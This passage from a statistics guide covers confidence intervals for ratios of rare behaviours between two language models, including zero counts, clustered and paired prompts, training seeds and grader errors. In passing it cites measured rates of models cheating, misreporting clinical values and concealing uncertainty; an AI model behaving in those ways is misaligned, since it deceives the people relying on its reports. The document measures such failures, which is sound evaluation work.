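### Adding a constant to the counts

Many programs avoid dividing by zero by adding a small constant to each count. Wei, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies*, give the general formulas, which add a constant c to the events and to the non-events in each group. When the samples are equal in size, the ratio becomes (8 + c)/c, so it depends heavily on the choice of c:

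| Constant added | Ratio | 95% log interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 | 0.16 to 41,000 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 0.98 to 294 |
| 1 | 9 | 1.1 to 71 |

The usual choice is 0.5. This gives an interval that includes 1, while the exact conditional interval excludes 1 even though it is normally the more conservative of the two.

NCSS suggests replacing zeros with a number such as 0.01, and reports that this gives the same results as other techniques. The lower end of the score interval does stay at 2.1, but the ratio becomes 800, with a log interval from about 0.000002 to 260 billion.

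The constant matters most when there are very few events. *Comparative safety profiles of dupilumab and nemolizumab in prurigo nodularis* notes that adding 0.5 changes the ratio for 1 event against 0 from infinity to 3, and treats this as an underestimate. Neither infinity nor 3 is a sound estimate. A single event has to come from one model or the other, even if their rates are equal, yet it produces the same ratio as 12 events against 4. *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data* warns that the constant can outweigh the data.

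Medical reviews show that the problem also occurs in less extreme cases. *The impact of continuity correction methods in Cochrane reviews with single-zero trials* compared results using a fixed constant with results from methods that don't need one. In about 30% of the meta-analyses, the odds ratio changed by at least 20%.

### Jeffreys smoothing

In their study of rare misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues used a standard version of this adjustment. For K events in N responses, Jeffreys smoothing replaces the observed rate K/N with

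(K + ½) ÷ (N + 1)

The adjusted rate, (K + 0.5)/(N + 1), is the posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior. It raises model A's rate from 0% to 0.025% and model B's from 0.4% to 0.425%. Laplace smoothing, (K + 1)/(N + 2), adds twice as much, and the researchers preferred the smaller adjustment.

Smoothing works well for scoring forecasts. If the forecast is 0%, a single event makes its likelihood score infinitely bad. A smoothed forecast of 0.025% implies an average of half an event in the next 2,000 responses and a 30% probability of exactly one. When the researchers express forecast error as a factor, smoothing also prevents one category with a zero count from making the average error across 20 categories infinite.

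The smoothed ratio, which adds 0.5 to each event count, is a poor choice for a headline figure when the baseline model shows no events. If the two samples are the same size, the ratio is always 2k + 1, where k is the number of events in the other model. Eight events give a ratio of 17 whether each sample contains 2,000 responses or two million.

An estimate can also be finite but uninformative. Williams and colleagues estimated GPT-5.4's rates in real use from its results on difficult prompts, by fitting a line on the log scale to the results of three earlier models. For extremist content, all three had zero events on those prompts. Smoothing made the logarithms finite, but the smoothed rate for a zero count depends only on the number of prompts. The estimate was 0.1 per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 4.6.

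### How the prior sets the Bayesian upper end

A Bayesian interval for the ratio has a finite upper end even when the baseline count is zero, but the prior almost entirely determines where that end falls. If A's true rate were 1 in 100,000, a sample of 2,000 would contain no events 98% of the time. At 1 in 10 million, it would contain none 99.98% of the time. A count of zero is almost equally likely at either rate, although the second rate makes the ratio 100 times as large.

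The table gives the results for 0 and 8 events with the same prior for both models:

| Prior | Median ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 998) | 5.8 | 1.4 to 43 |
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 12 | 2.0 to 355 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 36 | 2.8 to 17,000 |

From the first row to the last, the interval's lower end doubles, while its upper end grows about 400-fold. The interval depends mostly on the first number in the prior, which controls how much probability lies very close to zero. With Beta(0.1, 0.1), the upper end is about 10¹⁷. The prior's average matters much less. Beta(1, 999) has an average of 0.1% and the flat prior has an average of 50%, but they give almost the same interval.

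Winkler and colleagues found the same sensitivity to the prior when estimating the rate itself. For the contrast agent, the 95% upper bound was 1.8% under a flat prior and could be arbitrarily close to zero under other priors that statisticians call noninformative. They recommend a prior based on real knowledge. A prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was less than five times as high, gave an upper bound of 0.11%. For a language model, the prior could be based on the rates of its predecessors, but a reader who doubts the prior has no reason to accept the resulting upper bound.

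### Intervals that collapse to zero width

Some common methods report no uncertainty when every observation is zero. The width of the Student interval, the textbook interval for an average, depends on how much the observations vary, and 2,000 zeros don't vary. A bootstrap can only redraw the same zeros. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods in simulations of score differences between versions of a language model. On samples in which every difference was zero, the bootstrap and Student intervals could collapse to a single point at zero. Such an interval contains the true difference only if that difference is exactly zero.

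Two other methods still gave intervals with some width, because they use the known range of possible scores. One uses only the range, as Hoeffding's inequality does, and the other, the empirical Bernstein interval, also uses the sample variance. For yes-or-no labels, these intervals are safe but wider than necessary. With no events in 2,000 responses, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of about 3% and the empirical Bernstein interval gives about 0.5%, compared with 0.18% for the exact two-sided interval.

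Zhang and colleagues also apply the exact limit to scores. If two versions give identical responses to a prompt in all of n draws, the upper limit on the probability that they differ is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). Scores run from 1 to 10, so the limit on the average difference is 9 times that. After 64 identical draws it is still 0.5 points, and lowering it to 0.05 takes 663 draws.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) corrects the bootstrap by adding one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling. For model A, this gives an upper limit of about 0.15%, close to the exact limit. The corrected bootstrap doesn't produce a finite interval for the ratio, because about 37% of the resamples still contain no events for A.

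### When neither model shows an event

If both models have 0 events in 2,000 responses, the ratio is zero divided by zero. With no events to split between the models, the exact conditional method cannot rule out any ratio from zero to infinity. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) state in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* that studies with no events contribute no information about the risk ratio.

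Wei and colleagues nevertheless advise reviewers who combine many studies to keep those with no events in either group. In their reanalysis of COVID-19 data, including these studies changed the combined ratio. The two positions are compatible because some methods for combining studies estimate the average rate in each group and then divide one average by the other. A study with no events lowers both averages, but not necessarily by the same proportion. An evaluator with only one pair of samples has no other studies to combine them with.

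The counts do put an upper limit on each model's rate, which is 0.15% by the rule of three. A limit of 0.18% holds for each model with 97.5% confidence, and so for both together with at least 95%. At that confidence, the two rates differ by at most 0.18 percentage points in either direction, or about 2 events per 1,000 responses. If that is too small to matter in the planned use, the evaluator can conclude that the models are similar enough without knowing the ratio.

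When neither model shows any events, unequal sample sizes can make their risks look different. Suppose A has 0 events in 2,000 responses and B has 0 in 20,000. Adding 0.5 to each count gives a B-to-A risk ratio of 0.1, which makes B look ten times safer. The rule-of-three upper bounds, 0.15% for A and 0.015% for B, also differ by a factor of ten. Both gaps come entirely from the sample sizes. Wei and colleagues describe a correction in which the constant added to each count is proportional to that model's sample size. It gives a ratio of 1 here, but that value also comes from the added constants.

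## When models share prompts or a prompt is sampled repeatedly

The interval of 0.97 to 9.3 around the ratio of 3 assumes that models A and B each answered 2,000 separate prompts, once per prompt. In practice, evaluators often sample each prompt several times, and they usually give every model the same prompts. Repeated responses to one prompt tend to agree, so they carry less information than the same number of responses to different prompts, and the interval should be wider. Sharing prompts between models should make the interval narrower, because a prompt that elicits the behavior from one model often elicits it from the other, and some of the random variation from the choice of prompts cancels in the ratio.

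### Repeated samples from one prompt

Suppose each model's 2,000 responses came from 200 prompts with ten responses each, and the two models had different prompts. Let ρ be the correlation between two responses to the same prompt, where a response scores 1 if it contains the event and 0 if it doesn't. When the event is rare, ρ is close to the chance that a response contains it, given that another response to the same prompt does.

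If m responses to a prompt were independent, their number of events would have variance mp(1 − p). Correlation adds ρp(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of responses, so the variance becomes

mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. With ten responses per prompt and a ρ of 0.5, it is 5.5. The standard error of the log ratio grows by a factor of √5.5, from 0.576 to 1.35, and the interval around the ratio of 3 widens to about 0.2 to 42.

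Dividing the counts by the design effect gives the number of independent responses and events that would carry the same information. Here, the 2,000 responses are equivalent to 364 independent ones, and model A's 4 events are equivalent to less than one.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective events in A and B | 95% log interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 and 12 | 0.97 to 9.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 and 6.3 | 0.63 to 14 |
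| 0.25 | 3.25 | 1.2 and 3.7 | 0.39 to 23 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.7 and 2.2 | 0.21 to 42 |

*The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* builds intervals by putting effective counts into the ordinary log and score formulas. For the last row, the score formula gives an interval of 0.34 to 27. Neither the log nor the score interval is reliable with less than one effective baseline event.

In that paper's simulations, the 17 methods tested had median coverage between 94% and 96%. But the baseline rate was 20%, which is 100 times model A's. The simulations also included only samples for which all 17 intervals existed, which excluded some of the difficult cases. For one simulated data set, with 2 events in 158 observations in the control group, an older method gave no interval.

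However many times an evaluator samples a prompt, the responses never provide more information than 1/ρ independent responses would, where ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. If ρ is 0.5, ten responses to a prompt provide as much information as 1.8 independent responses, and a hundred provide as much as 1.98.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Evan Miller of Anthropic, reaches the same limit by splitting the variance into two parts. With n prompts and K responses to each, the variance of the measured rate is

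(variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt ÷ K) ÷ n

Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the within-prompt part of the variance. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, which makes ρ one third. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

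Miller also warns against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, just to reduce noise. At a temperature of zero, repeated responses are nearly identical, so ρ is close to 1 and the repeats add almost no information. Lowering the temperature can also hide a rare behaviour altogether, because if a model misbehaves on 5% of tries at its normal setting, its most likely response will usually be acceptable.

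### Counting the prompts that supply the events

An evaluator can spot clustering without estimating ρ by counting how many different prompts the events came from. If all 2,000 of model B's responses were independent, its 12 events would come from 12 different prompts about three times in four. If the events come from only 3 prompts, the responses are clearly clustered.

The same count gives a quick correction. Write y for the number of events from one prompt. When events are rare, the design effect is approximately the sum of the y² divided by the sum of the y, and the effective number of events is

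(sum of y)² ÷ (sum of y²)

Suppose that each of the 3 prompts supplied 4 of B's events. The effective number is 12² ÷ (3 × 4²) = 3, so the 12 events count as only 3, the number of prompts they came from. If one prompt had supplied 10 events and the other two 1 each, the 12 would count as only 1.4. Model A's 4 events, from 4 different prompts, still count as 4. With 3 effective events for B and 4 for A, the interval around the ratio of 3 runs from 0.67 to 13.

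This correction is right for claims about the broader set of prompts that the 200 were sampled from. An evaluator who only wants to know how the models behave on these exact prompts can ignore the uncertainty from sampling the prompts. The remaining uncertainty comes from randomness in the models' responses, which gives an interval of about 1.02 to 8.9. Most claims about a model's behaviour are meant to extend beyond the test prompts, so the wider interval is usually the relevant one.

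### How strong clustering is in practice

Clustered standard errors come from the social sciences, and the advice to use them for language model evaluations comes from Miller's paper. The formula takes the ordinary variance and adds, for every pair of scores in the same cluster, the product of their deviations from the average. If scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

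Miller applied it to Anthropic models on three public tests of accuracy:

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| MGSM (school maths) | 2,500 | 250 problems in ten languages | 1.88 | 3.5 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 1.2 |

The design effects are the squares of Miller's ratios. They differ so much across the three tests that an evaluator can't safely borrow one from another test. For MGSM, the figures imply a correlation (ρ) of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem.

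Rewordings of one prompt form a cluster too. For this reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Standard errors that are too small by that much need to be multiplied by 1.7 to 2.5.

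These figures mostly measure accuracy, but there is some evidence on rarer safety failures. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) gave the same 600 public prompts to six models and found that 5.9% of the 3,600 responses were more harmful than their prompts. They resampled the prompts 10,000 times, keeping the six responses to each prompt together, and got an interval of 4.5% to 7.4%. Treating the responses as independent would give 5.1% to 6.7%. The wider interval corresponds to a design effect of about 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.5 between responses to the same prompt, even though those responses came from different models.

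### Two models on the same prompts

Now suppose that both models answer the same 2,000 prompts, once each. The totals of 4 and 12 no longer contain all the relevant information, because it also matters how often the two models misbehave on the same prompt. Suppose 3 prompts trigger both models:

| | Event in A | No event in A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event in B | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| No event in B | 1 | 1,987 | 1,988 |
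| Total | 4 | 1,996 | 2,000 |

Let b be the number of prompts on which only model B shows the behaviour (9), and c the number on which only model A does (1). With x₁ and x₀ for the two models' total events, as before, the standard error of the log ratio is

√((b + c) ÷ (x₁ × x₀)) = √(10 ÷ 48) = 0.456

The interval is 1.2 to 7.3, compared with 0.97 to 9.3 for separate samples. SAS users can find the formula, with a worked example, in *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS*.

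For independent samples with rare events, the earlier formula gives a variance of 1/12 + 1/4, or 16/48, for the log risk ratio. When the models share prompts, the evaluator subtracts twice the covariance of the two log rates. Each prompt that triggers both models lowers the numerator by 2, so 3 such prompts reduce the variance to 10/48.

How much pairing helps therefore depends on the overlap:

| Prompts that trigger both | Only B | Only A | Paired 95% interval | Exact McNemar p |
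|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 4 | 0.97 to 9.3 | 0.077 |
| 1 | 11 | 3 | 1.04 to 8.6 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 1.13 to 8.0 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 1.23 to 7.3 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 1.35 to 6.7 | 0.008 |

If the models never misbehave on the same prompt, sharing prompts doesn't make the comparison more precise. Miller calls the gain from pairing "free" because evaluators usually give models the same questions anyway and only have to keep the results for each question. Readers can't compute the paired interval if an evaluator publishes only the two totals.

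### McNemar's test

The last column of the table comes from McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes. Prompts that trigger both models, or neither, don't show which model is worse, so the test uses only the prompts that trigger exactly one. If the two models had equal rates, each of those prompts would be equally likely to trigger either model. With 10 such prompts, the chance that 9 or more trigger only model B is 11/1,024, and doubling it gives p = 0.021.

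The exact version of the test tends to have a false alarm rate well below its nominal level. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculated false alarm rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5%, the rate averaged 2.0% for the exact test and 3.5% for the mid-p version, which never exceeded 5%. The paper recommends the mid-p version and advises against reporting the exact test at all. For 9 prompts against 1, the mid-p value is 0.012.

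Software that runs the test may also print an odds ratio of 9, which is b divided by c. This is the odds ratio within a prompt, and it doesn't estimate the risk ratio, even though events are rare. The ordinary odds ratio, computed from the two totals, is still 3.01. The two odds ratios differ because the 3 prompts that trigger both models count towards the totals but not towards b or c.

### Limits of the paired formula

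The paired standard error depends on very few prompts. If one more prompt had triggered model A alone, the ratio would be 2.4, with an interval of 1.04 to 5.6, and the exact p-value would rise from 0.021 to 0.065. The formula fails if both models misbehave on the same 4 prompts and no others, because b and c are then both zero and the interval around the ratio of 1 has no width. It also fails if the baseline model has no events, because it then requires dividing by zero.

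A paired score interval is a better choice at low counts. For the example, it runs from about 1.3 to 7.6. The R package ratesci provides the skewness-corrected interval for separate samples, and its guide *Paired contrasts* recommends a corrected version for paired data as well. The command for the example is `scorepairci(x = c(3, 9, 1, 1987), contrast = "RR")`, with the four counts in the order both, only B, only A, neither. In *Confidence Intervals for a Ratio of Binomial Proportions Based on Paired Data*, Bonett and Price (2006) offer an easier calculation that combines two Wilson intervals, and report that it does at least as well as an earlier score-type method by Nam and Blackwelder.

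### Shared prompts with repeated samples

Many evaluations give two models the same prompts and also sample each prompt repeatedly, for instance 200 prompts sampled ten times each. For each prompt, the evaluator can divide B's events on that prompt by B's total events across all prompts, do the same for A, and subtract A's share from B's. The sum of the squares of these differences estimates the variance of the log ratio. With one response per prompt from each model, this reduces to the paired formula.

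Suppose that five prompts supplied all the events:

| Prompt | Events in B | Events in A | Share of B's events minus share of A's | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | −0.333 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | −0.250 | 0.063 |
| Total | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0.319 |

The standard error is 0.565 and the interval is 0.99 to 9.1. Correcting for clustering but not for shared prompts would have given an interval of 0.59 to 15. The two corrections nearly cancel here, so the interval is close to the naive one, but with other data it could just as easily have been much wider or much narrower.

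The interval is also much too narrow, because it relies on a normal approximation with effectively five observations. A permutation test avoids that approximation. If the models behave alike on every prompt, swapping their labels on any prompt gives an equally likely result. Prompt 3 has equal counts, so swapping its labels changes nothing, and the other four prompts allow 16 combinations of swaps. In 6 of the 16, the gap between the two totals is at least as large as the observed 8, which gives a p-value of 0.375, compared with the roughly 0.05 implied by the interval.

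If the models differ on k prompts, the smallest possible two-sided p-value from this test is 2 ÷ 2^k. A p-value below 0.05 therefore requires at least six such prompts, no matter how many events occur on each.

### Resampling whole prompts

A bootstrap can handle clustering and pairing together if the evaluator resamples prompts instead of responses. The steps are:

1. Draw 200 prompts at random, with replacement, from the 200 in the test.
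2. For each prompt drawn, take all of its responses from both models.
3. Compute the risk ratio.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the ratios.

Resampling each prompt together with all of both models' responses to it preserves the correlation among those responses and the pairing between the models. If prompts come in groups, such as rewordings of one request or questions about one document, the evaluator should resample whole groups.

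As with independent responses, the bootstrap fails when too many resamples contain no baseline events, but here that depends on how many prompts produced those events. In the example only 3 prompts did, so the interval would have no finite upper end even if those 3 had produced 30 events. Ten such prompts is a more sensible minimum, though there is no sharp threshold.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a Python library for this kind of analysis. It takes a table with one row per response, listing the prompt, model and score. Its `cluster_ci` function resamples whole clusters, and its `compare` function runs paired tests, including the permutation test. The library's intervals for comparing two models are for the difference in scores, so an evaluator who wants a ratio still has to code the four steps above.

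Its version of McNemar's test is also conservative. It uses the exact form when the models differ on fewer than 25 prompts and a continuity correction otherwise. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both.

Hu and colleagues used paired tests to compare six models. Grok-4's responses were more harmful than the prompt 9.7% of the time, compared with 3.5% for GPT-4.1, a ratio of 2.8. In exact McNemar tests adjusted for the number of comparisons, Grok-4's rate was significantly higher than those of four of the other five models. The exception was DeepSeek-V3.1, whose rate was 7.8% (adjusted p = 0.099). Two separate samples with the same rates would have given a p-value of about 0.26 even before adjustment, so the shared prompts made the comparison considerably more sensitive. A language model graded the responses, and Hu and colleagues treat the results as indicating direction only.

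### Hierarchical models

Clustered standard errors need a fair number of clusters. Bowyer and colleagues studied small samples by simulating tests with grouped questions. Each group had its own success rate. These rates varied around an overall rate, and a second random quantity, d, controlled how much they varied. Here ρ equals 1/(d + 1), and d averaged 1, so responses within a group were often strongly correlated.

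In samples of 3 to 100 questions in total, both the ordinary interval and Miller's clustered interval fell short of their stated coverage when the sample was small. Of the methods compared, only a Bayesian interval based on a hierarchical model of the group rates had the right coverage at every sample size.

Their code draws 10,000 pairs of values for the overall rate and d from the prior. It weights each pair by how well it predicts the number of successes in each group, then resamples the pairs according to those weights. An evaluator could run this for each model, with prompts as the groups, and divide one model's resampled rates by the other's to get an interval for the ratio.

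Rare behaviour causes two difficulties. First, the prior for the overall rate is flat, so only about 100 of the 10,000 draws fall below 1%, and the result for a rate of 0.2% would depend on a handful of them. A million draws or more would fix that. Second, when only three or four prompts produce events, the data contain little information about how widely rates vary between prompts, so the prior for d largely determines the width of the interval, however many draws are used. The good coverage in the experiment may not extend to rare behaviour, because success rates averaged about 17% even in the variant where they were lowest.

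Fitting the statistical model separately for A and B also ignores the prompts they share. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) fits a single model to all the scores, with a fixed effect for each language model and random effects for questions and clusters. Miller's paired and clustered formulas are special cases of this model, which can also compare more than two language models. A logistic version is more suitable for rare yes-or-no outcomes, but its main coefficient gives an odds ratio within a prompt, like the 9 from McNemar's test. To get a risk ratio, the evaluator has to average each language model's predicted rates over the prompts, then divide one average by the other.

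### Training runs and random seeds

All of these intervals compare two particular models. A claim about a training method, such as that it triples the rate of a behaviour, also covers other models that could be trained the same way. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial parameter values and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in the seed can produce models with different rates of a rare behaviour. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes an author checklist on which researchers should state which sources of variation their error bars capture, with initialization and the overall run among the examples.

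Each training run is a cluster that contains all the responses from the resulting model. If the log rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of τ, and the evaluator has r runs for each method, the variance of the log ratio increases by 2τ²/r. Suppose τ is 0.5, so a typical run's rate differs from the median by a factor of about 1.6. Even with unlimited responses, the interval for the ratio of 3 is 0.75 to 12 with one run per method and 1.6 to 5.6 with five.

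Those figures assume τ is known. With one run per method, the evaluator can't estimate τ, because the effect of the method can't be separated from random variation between runs. With three runs per method, the evaluator can estimate τ roughly, but should use a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96 to allow for the uncertainty in that estimate. When large training runs are too expensive to repeat, developers can repeat a smaller or later stage of training and measure the variation there, or limit their claim to the two models they tested.

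## When the grader mislabels responses

Event counts such as 4 and 12 are really counts of a grader's labels, and a grader makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some real events and flags some responses that don't contain the behaviour. Its sensitivity is the share of real events that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of all other responses that it flags wrongly. (Many papers give the specificity instead, which is one minus the false-positive rate.) Together they determine the rate that the evaluator sees:

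observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Take true rates of 0.2% for model A and 0.6% for model B, and a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%:

A: 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.005 × 0.998 = 0.68%

B: 0.9 × 0.006 + 0.005 × 0.994 = 1.04%

The true ratio of 3 appears as 1.5, even though the grader labels more than 99% of responses correctly. In model A's 2,000 responses, the grader can miss at most 4 events, but it wrongly flags about 10 of the 1,996 responses that contain no event.

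### How false positives dilute a ratio

False positives add almost the same amount to both rates, and this pulls the ratio towards 1. How far depends on the share of the baseline model's flags that are real. For A the share is 0.18 ÷ 0.68, or 27%, so the ratio's distance above 1 shrinks from 2 to about 27% of 2. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, the results for other false-positive rates are:

| False-positive rate | Observed rate, A | Observed rate, B | Observed ratio |
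|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18% | 0.54% | 3.0 |
| 0.01% | 0.19% | 0.55% | 2.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.28% | 0.64% | 2.3 |
| 0.5% | 0.68% | 1.04% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 1.07 |

If the true rates were 20% and 60%, the grader with the 0.5% false-positive rate would give a ratio of 2.95. A grader that is excellent for a common behaviour can be nearly useless for a rare one. Kucharski, in *Small hallucinations, big problems*, shows that if a model errs 1% of the time and the event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, ten of every eleven flags are false. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) calculated that 63% of warnings from the best of six language model graders of medical agents would be real if 5% of runs contained an error, and 25% if 1% did. At model A's rate of 0.2%, about 6% of that grader's warnings would be real.

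The risk difference shrinks much less, from 0.40 to 0.36 percentage points, because the false positives nearly cancel in the subtraction. The observed difference is the true difference multiplied by 0.895, which is the grader's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate.

A confidence interval computed from the flags doesn't account for the grader's errors. With 14 flags for A and 21 for B, the interval for the ratio, computed on the log scale, runs from 0.76 to 2.9 and just excludes the true ratio of 3. Ten times as many responses would narrow it to about 1.2 to 1.9, so a larger sample would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong value.

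Missed events do less harm than false positives. If the grader has no false positives and the same sensitivity for both models, the sensitivity cancels out of the ratio. A grader that finds only half the events still gives a ratio of 3 on average, but the counts fall from 4 and 12 to about 2 and 6, which widens the log interval to 0.6–15.

### Unequal errors

All of this assumes that the grader errs equally often on both models. If both true rates are 0.2% but the false-positive rate is 0.5% on A's responses and 1.0% on B's, the observed rates are 0.68% and 1.18%, and B appears 1.7 times as bad as A. With 20,000 responses per model, the log interval would be about 1.4 to 2.1, which would look like strong evidence of a difference even though the true rates are equal. Unequal errors can also reverse a real difference. If B's true rate is 0.6%, three times A's, but the two false-positive rates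 are swapped, the observed ratio is 0.88.

As the true rates approach zero, the observed ratio approaches the ratio of the two false-positive rates, so it reflects the grader's errors instead of the models' behavior. If there are no false positives but the grader's sensitivity differs between the models, the observed ratio is the true ratio multiplied by the grader's sensitivity for B divided by its sensitivity for A. Even when each rate is a lower bound, as with AISI's cheating rates, dividing one by the other doesn't give a lower bound on the true ratio.

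This kind of sign reversal has happened with real models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark the reasoning of two smaller models on biology questions with known answers. Mistral Large accepted 99% of the correct answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 75% of those from Gemma 3. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen but scored 12.7 points lower on the raw labels. More than 70% of the answers were correct, so most of the error came from correct answers that the grader rejected. For a behaviour that occurs in 0.2% of responses, a much smaller gap in false-positive rates would be enough to reverse the sign.

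### Why a grader may err more on one model

A response's writing style can cause a grader to mislabel it. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of a safety method for audio-language models, people relabelled 500 responses without knowing which model wrote them or what the grader had decided. The grader had wrongly flagged 43 responses as harmful and missed 3 harmful ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to harmless related content, such as why the request was dangerous. A model that explains its refusals would therefore collect more of these false flags than one that refuses in a single sentence. The response grader that Hu and colleagues used made 233 false positives and 76 misses against human labels. Trigger words in harmless text accounted for 143 of the false positives, and an educational or explanatory framing accounted for 63 of the misses.

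A grader's error rate also depends on what it can see. Ghafouri's graders wrongly flagged 56% of correct runs when they saw only the agent's final answer, and 6 to 8% when they saw the full record of its actions and the data it received. Adding the agent's written reasoning to that record didn't help overall, and it made the graders 18 percentage points worse at separating runs with misreported clinical values from correct ones. The reasoning does help with other behaviours. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from their grader, the forecast error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. If one developer exposes its model's reasoning and another doesn't, the grader's error rates will probably differ between the two models, unless the evaluator withholds the reasoning for both.

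A language model grader may also favour responses from its own model family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. When the code failed, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own work 20 times as often as the work of unrelated models. If failing code is the event, GPT-5 has lower sensitivity to its own failures. It was also the most accurate grader, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so the baseline for this ratio is probably low too. Two of the 12 graders, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 235B, showed no self-preference on this test. On a separate test of following instructions, a majority vote of five graders reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

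Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a smaller effect when graders chose the better of two responses. Across 9,312 judgments, responses received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a grader of the same family than from the other graders. No grader was given its own output. Adjusting for familiarity, measured by how predictable each text was to the grader, reduced the effect by 61%. Choosing between two ordinary answers is a different task from detecting rare misbehaviour, so these figures can't be used as false-positive rates.

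Hiding the models' names takes little effort and removes one source of bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models scored selections of story constraints, which carry no writing style. The models did not favour their own selections when they graded blind, but they scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own, regardless of which model had made it. Ordinary text keeps its style even when the names are hidden. Sheahan and Carroll's OpenAI grader compared 15 models from four companies without seeing their names, and they acknowledge that it may still have favoured OpenAI's models. A second grader reversed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs of models, but it was also from OpenAI and could share the preference.

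### Checking labels by hand

For rare behaviour, the best first step is to have people re-check every flagged response, which in the example means about 34 out of 4,000. If they label correctly, they discard the false positives and leave on average 3.6 events for A and 10.8 for B, which restores the ratio of 3. The re-check also removes the error caused by unequal false-positive rates.

The checkers shouldn't see the model's name or the grader's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which makes people more likely to agree with it. If checkers receive only flagged responses, they know the verdict anyway, so the evaluator should mix in some unflagged ones.

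Those unflagged responses can also reveal missed events, provided that the evaluator draws them at random. The estimated total for each model is then

confirmed flags + number of unflagged responses × share of audited ones that contain the event

Auditing the flagged responses and a random sample of the unflagged ones needs no separate estimate of sensitivity, but a single missed event can reverse the result. Suppose 4 of A's 14 flags and 11 of B's 21 are correct, a ratio of 2.75, and people also audit 200 of each model's unflagged responses. If they find one missed event for A and none for B, that one event represents about 10 among A's 1,986 unflagged responses, which raises A's total to 14 and lowers the ratio to 0.8. If they find none for either model, the rule of three still gives a 95% upper limit of about 30 missed events for each. A random audit of this size can reveal that a grader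 misses most cases of a fairly common behaviour, but it can't establish that sensitivity is high for a rare one.

Planting known events can make up for the shortage. Ghafouri copied agent runs that had passed strict checks and inserted one error into each copy, which gave 416 faulty runs of eight types. The share of these that a grader flags estimates its sensitivity, and the share of the originals that it flags estimates its false-positive rate. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Sensitivity can also vary greatly by error type. The benchmark's original grader, a program, accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory test. If one model's failures are mostly of a type that the grader misses, the ratio will understate that model's risk relative to the other's.

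### The Rogan–Gladen correction

When there are too many flags to re-check, the evaluator can estimate the grader's error rates from a smaller human-labelled set, called a calibration set, and work backwards. Solving the first equation of this section for the true rate gives

corrected rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening. For model A it gives (0.679% − 0.5%) ÷ 0.895 = 0.2%. If the grader's error rates are the same for both models, the divisor cancels in the risk ratio:

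(1.037 − 0.5) ÷ (0.679 − 0.5) = 3.0

Sensitivity cancels out of the corrected ratio, so the false-positive rate is the only grader error rate that affects it. Estimating that rate at 0.4% instead of 0.5% would give a ratio of 2.3, and estimating it at 0.6% would give 5.5.

The calibration set therefore has to be large. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of a corrected rate θ as

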